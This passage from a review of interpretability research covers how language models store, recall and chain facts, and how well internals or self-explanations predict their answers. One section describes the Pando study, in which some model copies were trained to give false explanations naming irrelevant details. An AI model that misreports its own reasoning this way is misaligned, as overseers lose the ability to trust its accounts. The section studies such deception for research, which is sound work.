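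| Not encoded and not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall without it. The largest Gemma model encoded far more facts than the smallest, but also had more encoded facts that it could not recall.

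Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

Most models also did worse on reverse questions, in line with the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74.0%. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

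This conclusion doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question lets the model use the forward link. If a user asks which band first played at the Boardwalk and lists Oasis among the options, the model can start from "Oasis", retrieve the club, and choose the right band without storing any link from the club to the band. The result does show that the model stores the fact in some usable form, which rules out missing knowledge as the cause of its error.

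### How much of the gap comes from "some" and "all"

Part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from the two definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing every question, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It passes at least one of the two encoding questions with probability

1 − 0.1² = 0.99,

and all four knowledge questions with probability

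0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

This model would appear to encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though every question was equally easy for it. GPT-5's actual figures were 95% and 62%.

Real results aren't independent, because the questions concern the same fact. If a model always passed all six questions about a fact or failed all six, both figures would be 90%, with no gap. In the published results, GPT-5 passed both the direct pair and the reverse pair for about 65% of the facts it encoded. That share would be 61% if passing one pair were independent of passing the other, and 74% if GPT-5 passed the direct pair whenever it passed the reverse pair. The actual share is closer to the figure for independence, so requiring success in both directions accounts for a good part of GPT-5's recall gap. But even with direct questions alone, it failed at least one of the two wordings for 17% of the facts it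 encoded.

The definitions also affect the comparison between popular and rare facts. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one. If the results are independent, it would encode 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare ones, but know 85% and 63%. The seven-point gap per question shrinks to one point under the "some" rule and grows to 22 under the "all" rule. The calculated figures for knowledge nearly match Gemini 3 Pro's, but its actual encoding gap is five points, so encoding may account for more of the problem with rare facts than the headline comparison suggests.

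Calderon and colleagues' main conclusions held when they changed the share of correct answers needed to pass a question, even to 99%. They also ran 104 statistical tests comparing wordings close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones and found no significant difference. However, two wordings can have the same overall success rate while failing on different facts, and the "all" rule counts both sets of failures. A fairer comparison would use the same number of questions with and without the passage and apply the same rule to both.

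### Supplying the first token

The passage in an encoding test may be about a hundred words long. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give the model only the first token of the correct answer. They put it at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, a method they call *first-token cueing*. The idea comes from research on people who can't quite produce a word until they hear its first sound.

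They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the cue would give away the whole of a one-token answer. On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors, and between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar proportion of them.

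Giving a model the first token of the answer helped only when the token was correct for that question. A random token lowered average accuracy by 22.7 percentage points across the models. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. In the 8B model, the phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference, and the correct first token alone corrected more errors than all longer pieces of the answer combined.

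In many of these errors, the correct first token seems to have scored only slightly below the one the model produced. The cue corrected about two thirds of the errors in which the correct token ranked second to fifth, but less than a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand. The close cases fit the additive account of recall, in which a model can fail to produce a fact because another answer's total score is slightly higher.

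But a cue also contains information about the answer. If someone asks for the host city of the 1900 Olympics and says it starts with "P", a person can guess Paris without remembering the fact. The amount of information varies by language. The cue improved accuracy in all seven languages Sok and colleagues tested, but gains were small in Russian, where the first token is often one letter.

To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers designed a *crossed-cue control*. They took questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and prompted the model on each question with the first token of the correct answer and, separately, with the first token of the partner's answer. If one answer was Paris and the other London, the model continued from both "P" and "L" for each question.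 They matched the pairs so that the model gave the right and wrong tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. Each token is the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for its partner, which cancels out effects of the token itself.

| Model | Correct cue changed the answer | Wrong cue changed the answer | More confident after correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
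| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed both kinds of cue about equally often, so a changed answer is not a sign of recognition. The last column is more informative. It shows how often the models were more confident after the correct cue, which would be about 50% of the time if they had no relevant information. A simple interpretation of the 60% to 67% is that a model recognises the correct start in a fifth to a third of the questions and its preference is random in the rest.

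That is good evidence that the models have some relevant information, but that information may not be the fact itself. A model that has stored only that the 1900 host was a European capital could continue more confidently from "Par" than from the start of an African city's name. The answer categories were broad, and there were only seven. Sok and colleagues found the same preference with finer categories in Llama 3.1 8B, which makes partial information a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

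Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with the model's own reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 sampled chains of thought reached the correct answer for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues treat at least one success in 16 attempts as a sign that the model encodes the fact, and attribute this standard to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with Wikipedia passages and without thinking. One success in 16 is a much looser standard, because a model that guesses correctly 10% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

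A model may also be able to recognise the right start to an answer without being able to find it. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but this method gained only about as much as an ordinary search over likely continuations. The model was usually more confident after its own wrong start than after the correct one.

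### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking can help a model answer even single-step questions, such as where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on such questions with thinking on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions and counted how often at least one was correct. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It therefore brought out correct answers that repeated attempts without thinking had missed, rather than only making likely answers more likely.

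One possible reason thinking helps is that it gives the model more computation. Each extra token gives the layers another position at which to process information, and later positions can attend to the results. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Using the sentence only once helped consistently less, so the improvement did not come only from switching to thinking mode. On one set, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

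In a separate calculation, the model's accuracy with ordinary thinking was 27.9% and 56.9%. If the figures are comparable, meaningless filler provides most of the benefit of thinking on a single attempt. The content of the thinking mattered more when the researchers measured success over many attempts.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which the researchers call *factual priming*. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its earlier thinking, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It answered correctly, but failed when they replaced the facts with filler of similar length. Across both sets of questions, real facts worked considerably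 better than filler.

This may not always be strictly recall. The researchers removed statements that directly linked the answer to the question but left other mentions of the answer, so the model might have recognised the right name in the list instead of retrieving it from its parameters. It had still produced the name itself in its earlier thinking, so the whole process involved recall even if the final step did not.

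Priming can also mislead a model, because the facts it recalls may be wrong. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false, compared with 71.1% and 32.2% on the other set. Part of this difference probably arises because the model both recalls false facts and answers wrongly more often on hard questions. Among answers to the same question, the gap was smaller but still present. Keeping only thinking that contained facts, all of them correct, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other, but this required checking the facts with a web search.

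Calderon and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was that thinking might make answers more varied, giving the model more chances to succeed. For GPT-5 and other models trained to think, this can't be the main reason, because thinking also made their correct answers more consistent. When the researchers prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models more often gave at least one correct answer but were less consistent, as this explanation predicts. Gemma 3's lack of dedicated training in thinking may account for the difference, but the model families also differ in other ways.

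The model may instead infer the answer from related facts. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not directly know, compared with at most about 20% of the facts it did not encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mostly aids recall. The comparison doesn't fully exclude inference, because a model that lacks one fact about a band may also lack the related facts. It does support the encoding test, because the test used no thinking and its results still helped predict which answers thinking would recover.

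Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the difference between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

Current models may not use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default. Telling them to think step by step can help, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Ma and Hewitt also found that reinforcement learning can train models to retrieve stored facts better. The share of facts that thinking recovers therefore depends partly on the model's training, and a model that fails to recall a fact might succeed after further training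 that adds no new facts.

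## Using a stored fact in further reasoning

A model may recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin when asked for each fact alone, yet fail to combine them to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Researchers call this kind of prompt a *two-hop* question and the entity that links the two facts, here Texas, the *bridge*. The failure is much more common when the model has to answer immediately than when it can write out its steps.

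### What has to happen for the model to reach Austin

If early layers add stored information about the subject to its hidden state, as they do in GPT-2 and GPT-J, then the hidden state at "Dallas" must come to represent Texas. The words "state containing" come earlier in the prompt, so attention can carry information from them to "Dallas" and favour Texas over everything else the model stores about the city. The model must then use its remaining layers to look up the capital of Texas.

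Suppose that at layer 8 a model retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and at layer 5 the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It can answer a question about either fact alone, because a user who asks for the capital of Texas types "Texas", which passes through layer 5. But if the user asks for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, Texas appears only at layer 8, after layer 5 has finished, so the model can't retrieve Austin. It could answer if it retrieved the state at layer 5 and the capital at layer 8.

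Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if two facts were stored at random depths, the first would come before the second, as the look-up requires, about half the time. Extra copies make failure less likely. If the model stores each fact in two random layers, the look-up fails only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens one time in six.

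Once the model has written the intermediate step, "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is part of its input and passes through every layer, so the order in which the layers store the facts no longer matters.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so the model might have learned a direct link between them, or the whole question might have been in its training data. Researchers have to look inside the model for evidence of the intermediate step or use facts that rule out such shortcuts.

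### Evidence for a hidden first step

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps separately in three LLaMA-2 models. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, including "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, they replaced "Superstition" with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the original prompt gave "Stevie" a higher internal score at the end of the description. They also tried changing the relation, for example from "the singer" to "a plagiarist". To test the second step, they nudged the state in the direction that raises the score for "Stevie". They then checked whether the model's predictions became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Each test would succeed half the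 time by chance. The table gives the results for the best layer:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at identifying the bridge but no better at using it. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for at most 46% of the prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 45% (71% of 64%).

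Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types each had more than 64% of prompts succeed on both tests. Questions about the leader of the country with a given national anthem gave strong evidence for each step at all three model sizes. However, the tests recorded only whether a score moved in the expected direction, so they don't show how often the model answered correctly or how much the bridge contributed.

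### Rescuing a first step that comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared two-hop questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They excluded questions that the model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

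They copied a state into another prompt that led the model to name and describe what the state represented. They found the bridge in states at the end of its description in 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, mostly in early layers. But they also found it in 41% to 78% of the failures, so the models had often retrieved the bridge and then failed to use it.

Timing may explain some of these failures. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Of the six models, four had the bridge appear later in failures, and the other two had it appear slightly earlier.

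Biran and colleagues ran a stronger test called *back-patching*. They saved a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. In the Dallas example, this would mean taking the state at "Dallas" once it represented Texas and passing it through layer 5 again. The method adds no information from outside the model. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

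Those figures are generous because a question counted as rescued if *any* pair of layers led to the right answer. If each of the 496 pairs in a 32-layer model had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the answer by accident, 39% of the questions would appear to be rescued. But the real attempts were not independent, and the successes clustered where the timing account predicts. Inserting a state near the top of the network, where few layers remained, did not work. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet practical because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

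### When the layers are in the right order and the model still fails

Balesni and colleagues used pairs of invented facts to rule out shortcuts. In one typical pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

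The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and most combined them well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, the models did no better than chance. The two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from another question, so training had not produced even a weak tendency towards the right answer.

If storage order were the only obstacle, the models should have succeeded about half the time. Balesni and colleagues tested the effect of order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy on two-hop questions stayed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged recall of the single facts, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that storing the facts in the right order is not enough.

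Two changes to the training did help. When both facts about Russ and Hay appeared in the same document, the model could answer some two-hop questions, perhaps because it learned to predict Showing directly from Russ. It could also answer some when the second fact was real. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator without first writing "Scala". Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. Such a shortcut is very unlikely here, because no earlier text connected the invented person with Scala.

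It is not clear why a real second fact makes such a difference. Scala probably appeared in many contexts in the pretraining data, so the model may be able to look up facts about the language at several layers and from less precise internal states. By contrast, it learned Hay's birthplace from only a narrow set of sentences.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that how the model represents the bridge entity also matters. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as its next word. But to look up where Hay was born, later layers need a state that represents her as a person, as if her name had been in the prompt, and the state that produces the word "Hay" may not do this.

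*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides evidence for this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi fine-tuned the models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked two-hop questions that relied on those facts, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models could state the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Before the change, they had answered 51% to 54% of the equivalent questions correctly. In at least a quarter of the errors, the models gave the intermediate answer, such as "Japan", instead of the head of state.

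Shi then recorded the model's state after it read "This is about Japan" and copied that state to the end of the phrase describing the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Copying the state for an unrelated country didn't help. The model therefore had the second fact available but had lacked a usable representation of Japan.

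In unedited models, inserting the bridge by the same method helped in early to middle layers but not in late ones, so the layer where it appears seems to matter as well as its form. Unlike Balesni and colleagues' models, Shi's also had an old citizenship competing with the new one, so the two sets of failures may have partly different causes.

### The Dallas question in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question. They mapped which internal features influenced which others, then changed some of the features to test the map. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

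This is better evidence than a probe would give, because the researchers could manipulate the Texas step as well as detect it. But it covers only one question and doesn't show how often Claude works this way. Balesni and colleagues note that the same study found shortcut circuits operating alongside the two-step ones. "Austin" may therefore receive support both from Texas and directly from Dallas, much as several components add to the score of an answer in single-fact recall. Disabling the Texas step might not remove all of that support.

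### How well newer models do

Results from 2024 do not describe the best models of 2025. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models on natural facts already stored in them, without letting them write out any reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few training documents are likely to connect Tesla's age at death with radon.

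| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score is close to the 36% we would expect if each link succeeded independently 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The two sets contain different questions, so this may be a coincidence. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models are not always better at this task.

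Failure rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 100% on 50 easier two-hop questions that Anthropic used in 2026. No single failure rate applies to current models, and it would be wrong to infer from older results that they can't combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

### The J-space

Claude's representation of Texas would be more useful if the same representation could help answer questions about the state's capital, largest city or governor. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

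They began with words that a state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For layer ℓ, they calculated

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t),

where hₗ(t) is the state at position t and h_final(t′) is the final state at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that Jₗ would capture what a state tends to make the model write in general and not only in one context. Multiplying Jₗhₗ by the model's own table for converting final states into word scores then gives a ranked list of words (leaving out a rescaling step). They call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

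The method gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. The *J-space* consists of the states formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Its contents are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network and become tied to the next word in the last few layers, so the researchers concentrated on the layers in between.

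For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in these middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged them, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

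Swapping the bridge had its effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the bridge to find the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer "6", so that the model does not need to look anything up.

The rest of the state also contains information about the bridge, but the model seems to use little of it for these questions. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each bridge from other prompts that implied it. The part inside the J-space accounted for 10% to 15% of that representation's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28%, or 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

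One experiment tested whether a single representation can serve many purposes by replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space and asking for the capital, the language and the continent. All three answers changed to the correct ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so either the model handles those concepts elsewhere or the method identifies their directions poorly. The method also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token.

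The J-space also shows that successive reasoning steps take up layers. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, and 42 did so about eight percentage points later. The final answer, 49, followed only in the final layers. A longer calculation could run out of layers, which fits the lower scores on three-hop questions.

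In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

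Anthropic summarises these findings by saying that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts, but the evidence seems mixed. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions and on questions about a supplied passage, but both kinds of prompt already contain the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the normal score of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some trivia questions describe their subject instead of naming it, so answering them may need a hidden first step to identify the subject. A better test would separate these from questions that name the subject.

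### Conditions for using a fact

In the experiment with real second facts, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If recalling both facts were enough to answer a question that combines them, it should have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions, but it answered 20%. An input-output condition for using facts therefore has to specify more than a condition for stating them, such as how many steps the question needs, whether the facts appeared together in training, and whether the model may write before it answers.

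A mechanistic specification also needs extra conditions. The model must form the bridge entity while enough layers remain, and in a form that those layers can treat as a subject. At least one of those layers must also be able to supply the second fact. The first two conditions are much easier to meet if the model writes the bridge entity down.

A model can also use information that it fails to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked for the language, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage with the same replacement, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. A tester who only asked the model to name the language would conclude that it had misidentified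 the language, although it still had the information needed to continue in Spanish. The language was evident from the prompt, and the researchers caused the wrong report, so this doesn't show how often models use stored facts that they can't state.

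## Which specification better predicts new cases

A specification of recall should predict cases beyond the ones that suggested it. A fair test compares how well each kind of specification predicts a model's behaviour on new inputs, given the same earlier observations. Suppose those observations are records of a model naming the countries of a thousand cities. An input-output specification might predict further failures from how obscure a city is or how the question is worded, while a mechanistic one might predict them from whether the internal variable that carries the country takes the right value.

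Researchers have studied two versions of this test. In the first, they predict what the model will do before it runs on the new input. In the second, they judge whether an answer the model has already given is right, without checking a source. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because in the second researchers can also use the answer and the activations behind it.

### Scoring a prediction

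The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUC-ROC*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure K in *Inside-Out* counts pairs in the same way, but only among candidate answers to a single question, whereas here the successes and failures come from different questions.

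As with K, AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. A predictor that gives every success a 51% chance and every failure a 50% chance has an AUC-ROC of 1, although its percentages are almost useless. To estimate an actual probability, such as p(v | π, θ), the predictor must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions to which the predictor gives a 70% chance of success.

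### Checking how the model reached its answer

Huang and colleagues judged answers after the model had given them, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks:

- picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence
- judging whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice knowledge questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

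They also made two shifted versions of each task by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency symbol or the examples in the prompt. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

They compared three kinds of evidence. The first was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. The second was an ordinary probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The third was the value of internal variables that earlier research had shown to affect the answer. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses these variables. For questions about cities, it has five steps:

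1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly, and use interchange interventions to find the part of the state at the city's name that carries the country.
2. Run the new question, record the model's answer, and save that part of the state.
3. Run one of the correctly answered questions, but overwrite the same part of its state with the saved values.
4. Check whether the output matches the answer from step 2.
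5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other correctly answered questions. The share of matches is the score.

One of the shifts shows why this might work. The prompt gives two worked examples, both about cities in Suriname, and then asks about a city elsewhere, such as Lyon. Suppose the model copies the examples and answers "Suriname", while its state at "Lyon" still encodes France. Moving that state into an ordinary question produces "France", which doesn't match "Suriname", so the method gives the answer a low score. If the model had answered "France", the two would have matched. Computing the score doesn't require knowing which country Lyon is in.

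Counterfactual simulation scored 0.931 on this shift, compared with 0.739 for the better confidence score. Huang and colleagues also varied the country in the examples, which produced milder and more severe versions of the same shift:

| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
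| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence was just as good a predictor when the examples hardly affected accuracy, but became much worse as they did more harm. A likely reason is that whatever leads the model to copy the wrong country also makes it confident in that country.

Across the five tasks, counterfactual simulation predicted best on eight of the ten shifted tests. Its advantage was less consistent without a shift. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.810 and simulation 0.785.

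Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which activations the model uses. On the Suriname shift, a probe at the last token of the prompt scored 0.858. The same kind of probe scored 0.917, close to the result for simulation, when trained on the activations that carry the country. So interventions can make a probe predict better by showing which activations to train it on.

### Why the mechanism must already be known

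Counterfactual simulation requires first finding the variable in step 1. Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier research and used 10,000 pairs of inputs to locate the variables. The method therefore extends a known mechanism to new inputs, but helps little when nobody has proposed a mechanism for the task.

For the multiple-choice questions, the mechanism is only partly known. The questions cover 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law, which have little in common except the format, so the variable the researchers used represents the position of the chosen option. A match shows that the model settled on an option in the usual way, but not that it recalled the relevant fact. Huang and colleagues think this is probably why simulation did no better than confidence on the unshifted questions. This partial knowledge still helped when they added a fifth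 option reading "The correct answer is A", where simulation scored 0.810 and the better confidence score was 0.770.

In general, the better a variable performed in interchange interventions, the better it predicted correctness. But some variables in early layers strongly affected the output and still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A specification that predicts failures therefore has to include a step that the model sometimes gets wrong.

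The method should also miss false facts that the model learned in training. If the model learned to place a city in the wrong country, the state at the city's name will encode that country. Moving the state into other questions will reproduce the error, so the wrong answer will get a high score. Simulation should therefore be better at detecting answers that bypass the usual mechanism than at detecting false facts that the mechanism retrieves. The method still scored 0.924 on unshifted questions about cities, so firmly stored errors were probably not the main source of wrong answers there.

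The comparison seems to favour the mechanistic side for two reasons. First, each shift was designed to leave the correct way of solving the task unchanged, which is when a known mechanism should remain informative. Second, the only method that relied on outputs alone used the model's confidence in a single answer, while simulation ran the model again on many prompts. With the same number of runs, a tester could ask about Lyon after several different sets of examples and count how often the answers agree. This would probably expose the copied "Suriname" too, without access to activations, but the study did not include such a check.

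### When the model can explain itself

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, strengthened the behavioural side by letting some models explain their decisions. The predictor also had to forecast a model's decisions on new inputs without seeing the model run on them.

Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled details like its colour and year. Each copy learned a hidden decision tree that depended on one to four of the details. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decision tree correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation that named only irrelevant details.

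For each copy, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. Everything else stayed the same, so a difference in accuracy should reflect the extra information.

| Information in addition to ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
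|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about two percentage points. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, their explanations matched or beat every tool that used their internals. When the explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added about three to five points. These methods measure how strongly each detail in the input affects the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores. Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another, gave a reliable gain.

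Zhong and colleagues investigated why by analysing how much importance each tool gave to the details of a car. After they accounted for which detail it was and its value, whether the detail belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, compared with 19% for plain gradients and about 2% or less for the other tools they analysed. Several of those other tools mostly registered which details were present. Ordinary probes are limited in the same way, because they can detect what a model represents without showing whether the model uses it.

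The gradient methods were better at finding the relevant details than at predicting decisions, because prediction also requires working out the exact cut-off values. For rules with four details, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time. The tools helped most when there were few example decisions. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points for models without a truthful explanation.

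For comparison, a simple program with no access to activations took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten decisions. Its design used the fact that the rules were decision trees. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about the same as with plain gradients. In this experiment, knowing the general form of the rule helped prediction roughly as much as having access to the model's internals.

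### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the example decisions, the explanation and the new input already provide. If I = 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. A gain of five points requires at least 0.005 nats. If the explanation already contains the whole rule, I is zero and the best predictor gains nothing from the tool.

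This upper bound can be far above the real gain. A yes-or-no decision contains at most about 0.69 nats of information, for which the formula gives a maximum gain of 59 points, but perfect prediction is only 50 points better than guessing.

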